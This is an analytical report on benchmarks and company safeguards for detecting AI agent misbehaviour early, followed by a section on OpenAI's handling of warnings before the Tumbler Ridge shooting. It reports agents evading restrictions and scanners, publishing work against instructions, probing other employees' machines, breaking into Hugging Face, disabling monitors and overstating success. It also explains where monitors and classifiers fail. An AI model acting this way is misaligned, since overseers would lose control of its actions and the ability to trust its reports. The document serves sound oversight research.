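*PreAct-Bench* contains 1,000 paired trajectories from academia, law, cybersecurity, politics and daily life. For each task, GPT-5-mini wrote two plans of 5 to 10 steps, one with honest aims and one that serves a hidden unethical objective. The monitor sees only the steps before the first openly unethical one and has to classify the plan as ethical or unethical.

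In one example, a professor wants teaching assistants to grade 300 students consistently. The six visible steps include a shared rubric, practice sessions and a final review in which the professor can change any grade. In the two hidden steps, the professor raises the grades of chosen students. Only 3 of 15 models flagged the visible steps. The other answers are hard to call mistakes, since an honest professor might take the same six steps.

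The wording contains hints that are missing from the actions themselves. The professor asks for suggestions "to increase apparent transparency" and adds checks to "claim oversight". The researchers replaced many such phrases, but some remain, and a log of a real agent's actions might contain none.

The benchmark's score is based on F1, which combines precision and recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

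The Prefix Foresight F1 is this score for a monitor that is given a certain percentage of the steps before the first openly unethical one. Half the plans are unethical, so a monitor that labels every plan "unethical" has 100% recall and 50% precision, and so an F1 of 0.667. In the table, we averaged the 40% scores over the five areas.

| Monitor | All steps before the unethical act | First 40% of those steps |
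|---|---|---|
| People | 0.907 | – |
| GPT-5-mini (which wrote the plans) | 0.852 | 0.816 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.839 | 0.258 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.815 | – |
| Probe of Llama 3.3's internal activity | 0.774 | 0.044 |
| Always answering "unethical" | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| GPT-4o | 0.613 | 0.789 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.455 | 0.048 |
| Qwen3Guard models | 0.175–0.261 | 0.040–0.150 |

A monitor can score below 0.667 and still be better than guessing, because F1 doesn't count the ethical plans it correctly leaves unflagged. For instance, gpt-oss-120B missed 62% of the unethical plans, but its alarms were usually right. The Qwen3Guard models, trained to spot harmful requests and answers, seldom raised an alarm.

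The human score is probably inflated, because the researchers dropped annotators whose F1 was below 0.3 and warned the others that unethical plans may use neutral language. Even so, the annotators agreed only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.46 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The researchers asked both people and models whether the plan looked unethical, not what would happen next, so the scores measure suspicion at least as much as foresight.

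#### Fewer steps and more reasoning

Most monitors did much worse when they saw only the first 40% of the steps (two of six). Most of the useful evidence therefore seems to come shortly before the unethical act, when there is less time to respond. GPT-4o scored higher with fewer steps, which is hard to explain because extra steps should help a forecaster. In *JANUS* (2026), a monitor that guards agents against attacks and risky plans did better when it saw more of a run, as expected. On average, 28% of attacks succeeded when it saw only the first quarter of a run, and 7% when it saw all of it.

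Letting a model reason before it answers had mixed effects. Reasoning lowered Qwen3-30B's score from 0.796 to 0.588 and raised the share of unethical plans it missed from 27% to 52%. When reasoning models missed an unethical plan, they had often accepted a procedure because it looked official, or judged each step separately. But in another test, reasoning brought the models' risk estimates closer to people's ratings. Reasoning also made the smaller Qwen3-8B more selective. If 8% of plans were unethical, its precision would rise from 45% to 83%, but the share of unethical plans it missed would also rise, from 32% to 45%.

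#### When 8% of plans are unethical

The 8% figure is the approximate share of malicious requests in chatbot logs. *PreAct-Bench* uses it as a stand-in because nobody has a good estimate of how often agents misbehave. At this base rate, GPT-5.4 made no false alarms but missed 30.8% of the unethical plans. Gemma3-27B missed 13.9%, but about two-thirds of its alarms were false.

Gemma has a higher F1 than GPT-5.4. Among 1,000 plans, it would catch about 14 more of the 80 unethical ones but wrongly flag about 129 ethical ones. It is the better choice only if a miss does more than about nine times as much harm as a false alarm. None of the seven models in this comparison met the researchers' lenient standard of missing at most a quarter of the unethical plans and being right in at least 70% of alarms.

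GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms, but its false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.3%, assuming each of the 1,000 entries has its own ethical plan. The plans are also all synthetic, and an agent that works for hours takes far more than ten steps.

### Detecting the first rogue step

Felicia and colleagues based StepShield on 127 incident patterns, some of which they had seen while monitoring coding agents at work. Language models wrote pairs of runs on the same task. In the clean run the agent does the job, and in the rogue run it starts doing something unauthorised at a chosen step, such as sending passwords to an outside address. The main results come from 108 rogue and 108 clean runs based on patterns that the researchers had not used to develop the monitors.

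Their main measure is the Early Intervention Rate, the share of flagged rogue runs in which the monitor's first alert comes at the first rogue step or within the next three. The figures below are from the current revision and differ from those of January 2026.

| Monitor | Early Intervention Rate | Rogue runs flagged | Clean runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model as judge (GPT-4.1-mini) | 0.89 | 95.4% | 5.6% |
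| Pattern rules, with the judge for unclear steps | 0.40 | 75.9% | 44.4% |
| 847 pattern rules | 0.23 | 86.1% | 77.8% |
| 23 categories of forbidden behaviour | 0.08 | 24.1% | 25.0% |

A monitor that flagged every run at a random step would score 0.24, so the timing of the pattern rules' alerts was no better than chance. On average, their first alert came five steps before the first rogue step.

The Early Intervention Rate excludes missed runs, so a monitor could score 1 by flagging a single rogue run on time and missing the rest. Multiplying the rate by recall gives the share of all rogue runs flagged on time, which is about 85% for the judge and about 20% for the pattern rules. Another judge, based on OpenAI's o4-mini, also reaches 85%. It flagged fewer rogue runs than the first judge but a larger share of them on time, and it flagged only 0.9% of clean runs.

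This measure can count an alert as early even after the harm is done. The monitor checks each action before the agent carries it out, so an alert at the first rogue step can still block that step. An alert three steps later earns the same credit, although the agent has by then completed three unauthorised actions, the first of which may have deleted the database. The judge's typical alert came at the first rogue step, but even that alert responds to a confirmed hazard rather than a precursor.

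The results also vary greatly with how the researchers generated the runs. On a larger set of 1,278 runs, the same judge flagged only 62% of rogue runs and wrongly flagged 36.4% of clean ones, and its Early Intervention Rate fell to 0.59. Felicia and colleagues explain that they had developed the pattern rules on the same incident patterns, which made the clean runs unusually easy for the rules and unusually hard for the judge. They therefore trust the smaller set more, which is sensible, but it has only about 18 rogue runs for each type of violation, too few to establish how well the judge would do elsewhere.

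### The dispute over what counts as early

In *StepShield*, Felicia and colleagues count any alarm before the first rogue step as false, while *PreAct-Bench* tests only alarms raised before that step. Each rule suits the benchmark's data. For StepShield, the researchers told the models to write an ordinary run that diverges at a randomly chosen step, then checked that the earlier steps contained no violation. The agent isn't preparing for anything in those earlier steps, so they give a monitor little basis for predicting the violation. For PreAct-Bench, the researchers told the model to make the early steps lead causally to the later harm.

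Real agents could go wrong in either way. An agent that reads a web page containing hidden instructions may follow them at once, while one pursuing a goal its user would not approve of may first gain the access it needs. Neither benchmark measures how common each kind of failure is.

#### Runs that share a beginning

*StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents the clearest argument against early alarms, concluding that timely intervention matters more than early intervention. To train their monitor, Gu, Gao and colleagues created 512 pairs of runs that are identical up to the violation, where one element differs, such as the recipient of a message, and only one run breaks the rules. No monitor can tell the runs apart before that point, so an alarm on a shared step would also stop the harmless run.

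This is a good argument against stopping an agent on a shared step, but a weaker one against pausing it. To apply the threshold rule, we need to know only how often runs that begin this way end in harm, not which ones will. In the earlier example, a pause was justified at a probability of 0.06%. In matched pairs, the probability is always 50% because each harmful run is paired with a harmless one. The pairs therefore can't show whether a pause would be worthwhile in practice.

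Gu and colleagues allow for a milder response than stopping the agent. They mark three points in each unsafe run: the first visible sign of risk, the first violation, and the last step at which someone can still prevent the harm. During training, they reward the monitor for letting the agent continue before the first point, asking a question between the first and second, and stopping the agent from the second to the third.

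These marks also show which alarms come too late to help. One content filter flagged 43.7% of unsafe runs, but only 24.4% by the last step when the harm could still be prevented. The larger StepSafe monitor missed that deadline in 21.7% of unsafe runs and wrongly flagged about 25% of safe ones.

#### Separating early from premature

In *PASTABench*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also mark the first visible sign and count an alarm before it as premature. The window for a good intervention runs from that sign until just before the step that would make the harm irreversible. They tested 16 language models on 1,139 runs. On average, the models intervened prematurely in 46.6% of runs and late in 0.44%. GPT-4o did best, intervening within the window and naming the right type of hazard in 40.7% of runs.

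Every run in this test contains a hazard, so the results can't show how often a monitor would interrupt a safe run. GPT-4o also made the initial labels, which may have helped it score highest, although people who checked the labels agreed with 90.4% of them.

Sun and colleagues then replaced alarming words, such as "knife" and "transfer", with neutral ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro's intervention moved from premature into the window in 10.1% of runs, compared with 2.4% for QwQ-32B, an open-weight model. Sun and colleagues take this as evidence that Gemini follows the developing risk and that the open-weight models depend on keywords. But if a model's premature alarms disappear when the keywords are removed, it must have been reacting to them, so the result may show nearly the opposite.

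#### Early relative to what

Whether an alarm is early depends on which event it is meant to prevent. *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) studies attacks that plant a harmful program in separate fragments, which the agents later assemble. The paper's detector flagged almost no runs before the first fragment appeared, when an alarm would be, in the paper's words, "a guess rather than a detection". It then flagged 99.1% of the attacks, typically six steps after the first fragment. That is too late to prevent the planting, but it can leave time to prevent the assembly.

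*HINTBench* (2026) cuts each unsafe run after its first risky action. The best model scored 64 out of 100 on these partial runs and 80 on complete ones, so partial runs are harder to judge even though they include the risky action.

| Benchmark | What the monitor has to do |
|---|---|
| *PreAct-Bench* | Recognise an unethical plan before its first openly unethical step |
| Felicia and colleagues | Raise the first alert at the first rogue step or up to three steps later |
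| Sun and colleagues | Intervene after the first visible sign and before the harm becomes irreversible |
| Gu and colleagues | Intervene no later than the last step at which the harm is preventable |
| *HINTBench* | Recognise an unsafe run once its first risky action is visible |

### The same judge when harm is rare

Felicia and colleagues calculate that their judge would have 60% precision if 8.1% of runs were rogue. That figure is uncertain because it relies on a false-positive rate estimated from only six false alarms on 108 clean runs. The true false-positive rate could plausibly be from 2.6% to 11.6%, which would put the precision between 76% and 42%.

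The base rate matters much more. If one run in 10,000 were harmful, the precision would be

$$\frac{0.954 \times 0.0001}{0.954 \times 0.0001 + 0.056 \times 0.9999} \approx 0.0017$$

or about 0.17%, which is one true alarm in 588. A company with 100,000 runs a day would get about 5,600 alerts, of which nine or ten would be right.

The alarm is still informative, because a flagged run is about 17 times as likely to be harmful as an average one. Under the thresholds from the office assistant example, a 0.17% probability of harm is high enough to justify pausing the run so someone can read the draft, but far below the 6.25% needed to justify a shutdown.

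### Stopping a chatbot partway through an answer

Monitors that check a chatbot's answer as it appears face the same problem on a smaller scale. Acting on the first few words means relying on little evidence, but waiting for the full answer either delays the user or exposes them to harmful text. In *From Judgment to Interference* (NeurIPS 2025), Li, Sheng and colleagues trained a monitor to score each token as the chatbot produces it. The monitor stops the answer once it has counted a set number of harmful tokens.

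The monitor matched models that read the complete answer, with an average F1 above 0.95, and stopped harmful answers after 18% of their length on average. Requiring more harmful tokens before stopping raised precision from about 84% to 98% but lowered recall from about 99% to 91%. *SentGuard* (2026) reports that decisions based on single tokens are unstable and often produce false alarms, so it checks whole sentences instead.

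Much of the evidence that an answer will be harmful is available before the answer begins, so stopping after 18% of it takes less foresight than it may seem. In the data that Li and colleagues collected, 98.8% of the harmful answers followed a harmful request, compared with 37.5% of the harmless ones. Because the monitor has access to the request, it mainly has to detect whether the chatbot is complying or refusing, which is often clear from the first sentence.

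#### Measuring the risk of an unfinished answer

Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, train a monitor to forecast the risk that an unfinished answer will become harmful. They have four language models each complete the answer four times, score how harmful the 16 endings are, and use the average as the risk the monitor learns to predict. An answer that stops just after introducing the first step of building a bomb gets a high score, although it doesn't yet contain anything dangerous. A harmless opening such as "The" gets a low score even if the original answer turned out to be harmful.

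The forecasting monitor intervened by the end of the first unsafe sentence in 92.6% of 813 unsafe answers, compared with 89.9% for a monitor that only detects text that is already unsafe. The two had almost the same false alarm rate on harmless answers that resemble unsafe ones. But in 91% of the test answers, the first unsafe sentence was also the first sentence, which left almost nothing to forecast from, so the small gain may have another cause.

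### What a decisive benchmark would need

The same method could settle much of the dispute over agents. Researchers could restart an agent many times from the same prefix and count how often harm follows. They could then judge an alarm by whether that risk justified the response, regardless of how the original run ended. For example, if a prefix leads to harm 10% of the time, an alarm that triggered a pause there would be right even if the original run ended well. This takes a lot of computing power, since measuring a risk of about 10% to within 5 percentage points requires roughly 140 restarts from each prefix.

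Researchers would still need to mark the first visible sign, the first violation and the last chance to prevent the harm, preferably without using a model they are also testing. Training monitors on such marks can greatly reduce false alarms. In *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026), monitors trained only on each run's final outcome wrongly stopped 87% to 93% of successful runs, compared with about 28% for monitors trained on the step where a run went wrong.

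The benchmark would need far more harmless runs than harmful ones, including many with the same early signs. If one run in 10,000 is harmful and we want half the alarms to be right, a monitor with the judge's recall can raise only about one false alarm per 10,500 harmless runs. Showing a rate that low with 95% confidence would take about 31,000 harmless runs with no false alarms, while the main StepShield results are based on 108 harmless runs.

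Each monitor should also have to beat simple rules, such as flagging every task of a certain kind or every long run. In one *CatchBench* (2026) test, using the links between an agent's steps seemed to improve early predictions of failure on software tasks, but after fuller adjustment for the size of the run, it was no longer clear whether there was any gain.

The last stage has to be a live test of the intervention. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) recommends a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks, each run with and without the intervention. A pilot of that size can measure how often an intervention rescues or ruins an ordinary task, but not how often it prevents a harm that occurs once in 10,000 runs. For rare harms, researchers would have to provoke the dangerous situations and weight the results by how common each one is in real use. Those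 weights would probably have to come from the companies that run the agents, because incident logs can be proprietary, as were the ones that Felicia and colleagues saw but could not publish.

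## What companies report about pausing agents at work

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of how their agents had misbehaved at work and how the companies had begun to interrupt them. Unlike benchmarks, these accounts describe real tasks and users, but each company decides which incidents and figures to publish.

### OpenAI's long-running model

In July 2026, OpenAI described a model that had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry and could work alone for very long periods. The company allowed limited internal use and monitored it. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when a restriction blocked them, but this one often kept looking for a way around it.

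In one test, the model had to find a faster way to train a small language model, a task taken from a public contest. It had instructions to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service, but it followed the contest's rules, which required public submission. It spent an hour getting past the restrictions on outside access and then published its method. OpenAI quickly withdrew the submission, but other entrants had already seen it, and six later record-breaking entries cited it.

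For most of that hour nothing had left the company, so anyone who noticed the repeated attempts could have prevented the whole loss by pausing the model. Withdrawing the method after it became public prevented almost none of the loss.

In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. A security scanner blocked the first attempt, and the model tried again while telling the user that it was avoiding the scanner. A monitor would only have needed to read these steps together, since there was no deception to see through.

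OpenAI then paused internal access to the model. In *openai shares some alignment problems*, thezvi quotes an OpenAI employee who called the system "well loved" and said that taking it down set back the company's own progress. Before restoring access, OpenAI turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions on long runs and gave users a better view of its actions. It also added the trajectory-level monitor, which can pause a session and prompt the user to check it.

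#### Replaying the failures

To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be low-severity. It does not give the number of tasks or the share of misaligned actions caught. The test also favours the safeguards, because OpenAI had designed them in response to failures like these. And a replayed task doesn't always go wrong in the same way, so some of the improvement could be due to chance.

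Two of the published misses raise the question of how OpenAI judged severity. In one, the model explored its user's other machines and tried to enter some belonging to other employees, without a good reason. In the other, it issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on a machine, but the command timed out before it ran. NRC's analysts would have scored this near miss by what could have happened, giving little weight to the timeout. The damage would have stayed on one machine, though, so "low" may still be the right grade.

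OpenAI describes the first version of the safeguards as deliberately conservative and says it has kept tuning them to reduce unnecessary interruptions. It gives no false-alarm rate for any version, and the replay could not have produced one because every replayed task had gone wrong before. OpenAI may well have the data to estimate the rate, since users decide whether the work should continue each time the monitor pauses a session. The share of pauses they override is a rough estimate of the share that were false, though it would be too high if users clicked "continue" out of habit.

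The company also reports no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access. The more sessions there were in that period, the more reassuring this is. If there were 1,000, the true rate of serious circumvention could still be as high as three in 1,000.

thezvi objects that a developer who keeps patching the latest problem is "sitting on a time bomb". The repairs at Davis-Besse, which fixed only that plant, had this weakness. The objection applies well to tests built from past incidents. It applies less to a monitor that reads whole trajectories, which might recognise a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.

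### An alert that did not stop the work

On 27 June 2026, a cybersecurity tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by agents in an evaluation. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that responders found agents moving through the company's network in a way nobody had intended, and that on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. A month earlier, an internal team had seen an agent use the same method and had seen agents go online without permission. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and ran their own code on 41 of its production servers.

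Going online without permission was already a violation, and also a precursor of something much worse. As an invented example, suppose stopping the evaluation would have cost $50,000 in staff time and computing, and would have averted 80% of a $10 million loss from a breach. The threshold rule would then justify stopping if the chance of a breach was above about 0.6%. An evaluation is easier to stop than most work because no customer is waiting for the result.

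OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals. To judge the staff fairly, we would need to know how many similar alerts they had handled that turned out to be false alarms. Even so, they had milder options than ending the evaluation, such as cutting its network access for a few hours while someone investigated. Under the 30-minute limit in OpenAI's staged detection system, anyone who wanted the evaluation to continue would have had to show that it should.

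OpenAI's investigation also found that training may have encouraged the behaviour. Agents sometimes received a positive reward after completing a task by an unintended method, which makes a model more likely to use such methods again. If developers don't act on an early warning sign during training, they may therefore make later harm more likely as well as fail to prevent the immediate harm.

OpenAI published its account of the long-running model on 20 July, the day after agents in an evaluation began breaking into the company's own systems. The statement that nobody had seen serious circumvention covered only one redeployed model, so even if true, it provides little information about the company's other agents.

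### From reading finished sessions to interrupting them

In March 2026, OpenAI described a monitor that reviewed its internal coding agents' sessions after they ended. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, the company's most powerful model at the time. It covered about 99.9% of internal coding traffic and read everything the agent had seen and done, including its written reasoning. People reviewed the more severe cases within 30 minutes. OpenAI reported that its agents could too readily work around restrictions to finish a task, but that it had found no sabotage or scheming.

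A review after a session comes too late to give warning during that session. It can still prevent later harm, because a company that finds a recurring problem in the agent's behaviour can retrain the model or tighten the agent's permissions. A later review can also use the complete trajectory. TRACES, for example, detected more than twice as many unsafe runs once it had access to every step.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published in October, describes a system meant to let people intervene before an incident escalates. It has four automated layers, followed by a human response:

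- Layer 0: activation probes, which are small detectors that read the model's internal activity
- Layer 1: a reviewer based on a language model
- Layer 2: an investigative agent
- Layer 3: an automated investigation.

This resembles the staged detection in OpenAI's account of cyber-critical models. A monitor that has to keep up with every running agent can't use as much computing power on each one as someone reading finished sessions can, so it needs a first check that uses little computing power.

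Suppose, as an invented example, that a company runs a million sessions, of which 100 are harmful, and that each of four layers passes on 90% of the harmful sessions it receives and 10% of the harmless ones. The first layer would flag about 100,000 sessions, far too many for people to read. After all four, about 166 remain, and 66 of them are harmful. But the layers have missed 34 of the 100 harmful sessions, and each layer has used up some of the lead time.

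That calculation assumes that the layers make independent mistakes. Layers built on the same model as the agent may share its blind spots, and in the worst case a monitor could cooperate with the agent it watches. Monitoring the same session with different models, including older ones, reduces this risk. The safeguards are also vulnerable, as *OpenAI agents disabled internal misbehavior monitoring system* (Rao, 2026) reports.

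### Checking each action before it runs

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an alternative, introduced in March 2026, in which software makes most of these decisions. The agent can read files and edit them inside the project without a check. A classifier, which is a language model, checks riskier actions, such as most shell commands and requests to websites, and can block them before they run. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action.

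The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a yes-or-no answer without reasoning and has instructions to lean towards blocking. If it would block the action, a second stage considers the same material again, this time reasoning step by step. Anthropic tested both on real and synthetic actions:

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, in 10,000 real ones | 8.5% | 0.4% |
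| Dangerous actions missed, in 52 real ones | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to leak data missed, in 1,000 synthetic ones | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17% miss rate is the most relevant because it comes from real mistakes by overeager agents, but with only 52 cases the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up some proposed code changes has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

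If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the second stage avoids about 81 needless blocks per 1,000 actions and lets through about 0.1 additional dangerous actions. The second stage is therefore worth using if a dangerous action is less than about 780 times as bad as a needless block. A needless block usually leads to only one retry, because the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to proceed. Deleting a production database is far more than 780 times as bad as a retry, so on this calculation the first stage alone would be better for such cases.

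Blocking harmless actions can interrupt users as well as make the agent retry. Auto mode brings in a person after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Because it blocks 8.5% of harmless actions, an agent doing nothing wrong would reach 20 blocks after about 235 actions. Users who are interrupted too often can also turn the checks off. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions begin in a mode that skips permission prompts. A slightly less sensitive classifier may prevent more harm than a stricter one if users are more likely to leave it on.

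#### Repeated blocks as a warning

Most of auto mode's rules concern actions that already go beyond what the user allowed, such as deleting shared files, so it mainly stops confirmed hazards at the last moment. But in one example from Anthropic's incident log, an agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials. Auto mode would block that search before the agent had misused anything.

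The limits on repeated blocks also respond to an early warning sign, because each block makes it more likely that the agent is pushing towards something the user would not want. If false blocks were independent, three in a row would almost never happen by chance, but they probably cluster, since a wrongly blocked agent may try a similar action next. The limit of 20 blocks in total has a different weakness because the count, unlike a CUSUM score, doesn't fall after ordinary steps. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, an agent doing nothing wrong would reach the limit after about 5,000 actions. This could be a problem for an agent that runs for days, though hardly for one that works for an afternoon. If an agent reaches either limit and there is nobody to ask, Claude Code ends the process.

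At Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions include at least one block. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful without slowing legitimate tasks. But if sessions averaged about 26 actions, false blocks alone would produce the same 10%. Gusto's engineers could estimate how many blocks are false by reviewing a random sample of blocked actions.

### How well people review prompts

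Users accepted 93% of permission prompts in Anthropic's March account and 97% in its August one. Most of the commands are safe, so these rates don't prove that users are careless. To find out how people respond to a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour, and approving the command had no effect.

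The testers rejected the dangerous command in 143 sessions (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Auto mode caught 800 that the testers approved, and the testers caught only 6 that auto mode allowed. Requiring both to approve each command would have raised the share caught from 89% to just under 90%. The testers also rejected fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which fits the evidence on alarm fatigue.

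The testers had no stake in the projects, so developers protecting their own code might do better. Anthropic's usage data also suggests that people pay more attention when the question is worth answering. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual commands. Some of them presumably just prefer another approach, but a plan also shows the reviewer the whole sequence before the agent has done anything. Asking users to approve a plan may be a better early response than asking them to approve each step.

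Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions where people approved actions manually and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because a language model graded the harm and users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. It also covers only flagged sessions. If auto mode sessions were flagged more often for trivial reasons, a smaller share of them would contain serious harm even if auto mode prevented no harm.

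### When the agent stops by itself

An agent can also stop to ask before anyone interrupts it. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, the agent's reasons for stopping included gathering diagnostic information or test results (21%), clarifying a vague request (13%) and asking for missing credentials or access (12%). Auto mode blocks the agent from searching for credentials, and asking for them is the safe alternative.

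People interrupt agents more often as they gain experience. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted in 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of the agent's work), while more experienced users interrupted in about 9%. Over the same range of experience, the share of sessions in which users let every action through automatically rose from roughly 20% to over 40%. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users watching for trouble instead of approving each step. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which people interrupt more often.

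These interruptions provide little evidence about preventing harm. People most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and another 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. None of the five most common reasons was about danger, although some corrections may have prevented harm.

#### What companies ask of the agent

Anthropic trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, and encourages other developers to do the same. When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives an instruction to respect the boundary in good faith and find a safer path instead of working around the block. Asking a question and looking for a safer path both take little effort and can be reversed.

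Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions but doesn't report how often. A researcher could estimate the rate by letting copies of the agent continue without an answer and counting how often they do what the user would have chosen.

The threshold rule can be used to estimate roughly how many unnecessary questions are acceptable. Suppose a question takes the user two minutes and a wrong guess wastes an hour. Asking is worthwhile when the chance of guessing wrong is above one in 30, so up to 29 questions out of 30 could be unnecessary without the agent being too cautious. But if the user has gone to bed, the same question could hold up the work until morning. An agent on a long task would do better to ask its questions at the start, or to work on other parts of the task while it waits.

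Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Some of the earlier interventions were probably corrections that a more capable agent no longer needed, so fewer interventions don't necessarily mean less safety.

### What outsiders can check

Company reports are good evidence that a kind of failure happens, because a company has little reason to invent an embarrassing incident. They are much weaker evidence of how often it happens or how well a safeguard works, since the company chooses which cases to report and often sells the safeguard. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) acknowledges that monitoring, fixed tests and deliberate attempts to provoke misbehaviour all have limitations.

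Outside reviewers who see only a company's own report can find weak arguments in it, but they can't discover incidents that the company left out. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's case based solely on the company's internal report. The reviewers wrote it for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

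Independent tests can also give very different results from a company's own. Anthropic worked with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, which inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises another test, made up of 128 deliberately ambiguous requests to change computer systems. Auto mode's miss rate depended heavily on the test:

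| Test | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| Attacks inserted by Apollo, after Anthropic had strengthened auto mode | 7% |
| Clearly dangerous commands from the study with paid testers | 11% |
| 52 real actions by overeager agents | 17% |
| 128 ambiguous requests | 81% |

The highest figure comes from a secondhand summary, and many of the risky changes in that test were file edits that auto mode doesn't send to its classifier. The versions of auto mode also differed. But the pattern makes sense, because Anthropic's own analysis found that the classifier mostly errs in judging what the user has agreed to, which is hard to judge when a request is ambiguous.

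Outsiders can sometimes measure base rates too. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions from a public collection and the research organisation Transluce's own work. Around 2% of sessions included severe cases of evading a monitor, and around 2% included severe cases of overstating success, though the two groups may overlap. In some cases, agents merged code without authorisation or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved it.

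At a base rate of 2%, about 26% of the alarms from Felicia and colleagues' judge would be correct if it detected these behaviours as well as it detected rogue runs in its main test. The 2% estimate is sensitive to error. If the method used to produce it wrongly counted 1% of ordinary sessions as severe, about half of the cases it found would be false positives.

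## Warning signs in chatbot conversations before violence or suicide

A false alarm about a chatbot conversation can harm the user, who may lose an account or get a visit from the police because of a joke or a short story, whereas a coding agent that auto mode wrongly blocks usually tries again. Missing a real warning sign can end in someone's death. The company running the chatbot also has little evidence, since it sees only what the user writes and learns nothing more once the user stops.

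### What OpenAI knew before Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar shot and killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then five students and an educator at the local secondary school (Q107, *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy*). She then killed herself. Police allege that she also injured about 25 people (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting*, 2026).

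The previous June, she had spent several days describing scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT. The chats set off automated alerts, and OpenAI employees debated whether they pointed to a real threat, according to Israel National News, citing The Wall Street Journal. According to a law firm's summary of the same report, Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, about a dozen employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to tell the Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided against it.

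The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reports that OpenAI's threshold for a referral was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and that the company said it had found no credible or imminent planning. OpenAI closed the account for breaking its usage policy, but employees contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police only after the shooting.

Waiting for a clearer sign is reasonable if the observer is likely to see it. Banning a user makes the company less likely to see later signs, and it leaves the person free to act. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's vice president of global policy acknowledged that Van Rootselaar had used a second ChatGPT account (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who come back, but it discovered this account only after her name became public.

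Requiring danger to be imminent also made a miss more likely, because someone eight months away from an attack may have no date or firm plan. Such a rule tends to reject the cases that leave the most time to act.

Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the attack. That depends on what police could lawfully have done about descriptions of imagined violence. Hindsight bias is less of a worry here than in most accident reports, because some employees argued for a referral at the time. But to judge the leaders' decision fairly, we would need to know how many other users had written similar things and harmed nobody.

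#### How the policy changed

Two weeks after the shooting, Canadian ministers called OpenAI's safety team to Ottawa. Justice Minister Sean Fraser said the government would make changes itself if the company did not make them very quickly, The Logic reports. In a letter of 26 February, O'Leary described looser criteria, under which OpenAI can make a referral even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that, under these criteria, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025.

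O'Leary dated the work on the new criteria to "several months ago". Global News asked OpenAI exactly when the changes took effect, after getting no answer to similar questions the day before. The date matters because if OpenAI loosened its criteria in the autumn of 2025, it could have reviewed the accounts it had already banned and found this one before the attack. AI Minister Evan Solomon later said the company would re-examine old cases and report any that met the new standard. OpenAI did not specifically confirm this, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*.

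### OpenAI's ladder of responses

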